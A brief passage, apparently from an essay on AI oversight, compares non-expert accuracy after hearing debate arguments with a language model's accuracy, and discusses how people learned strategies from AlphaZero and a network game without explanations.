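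Background knowledge of a subject was harder to replace. Non-experts were right 58% of the time after hearing both sides, while GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time on the same kind of question before it was given either side's arguments. The comparison is rough, because people and language models differ in many ways other than their knowledge of supersonic aircraft. The only people shown to have learned AlphaZero's concepts from its moves were already among the best chess players in the world.

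None of these experiments gave an overseer an explanation of why a heuristic works, so they can't show how much an explanation would help. The grandmasters and the people in the network game improved without one. In each case there was a clear measure of success, the strength of a position or a total of points, so people could recognise a good strategy before anyone could explain it.
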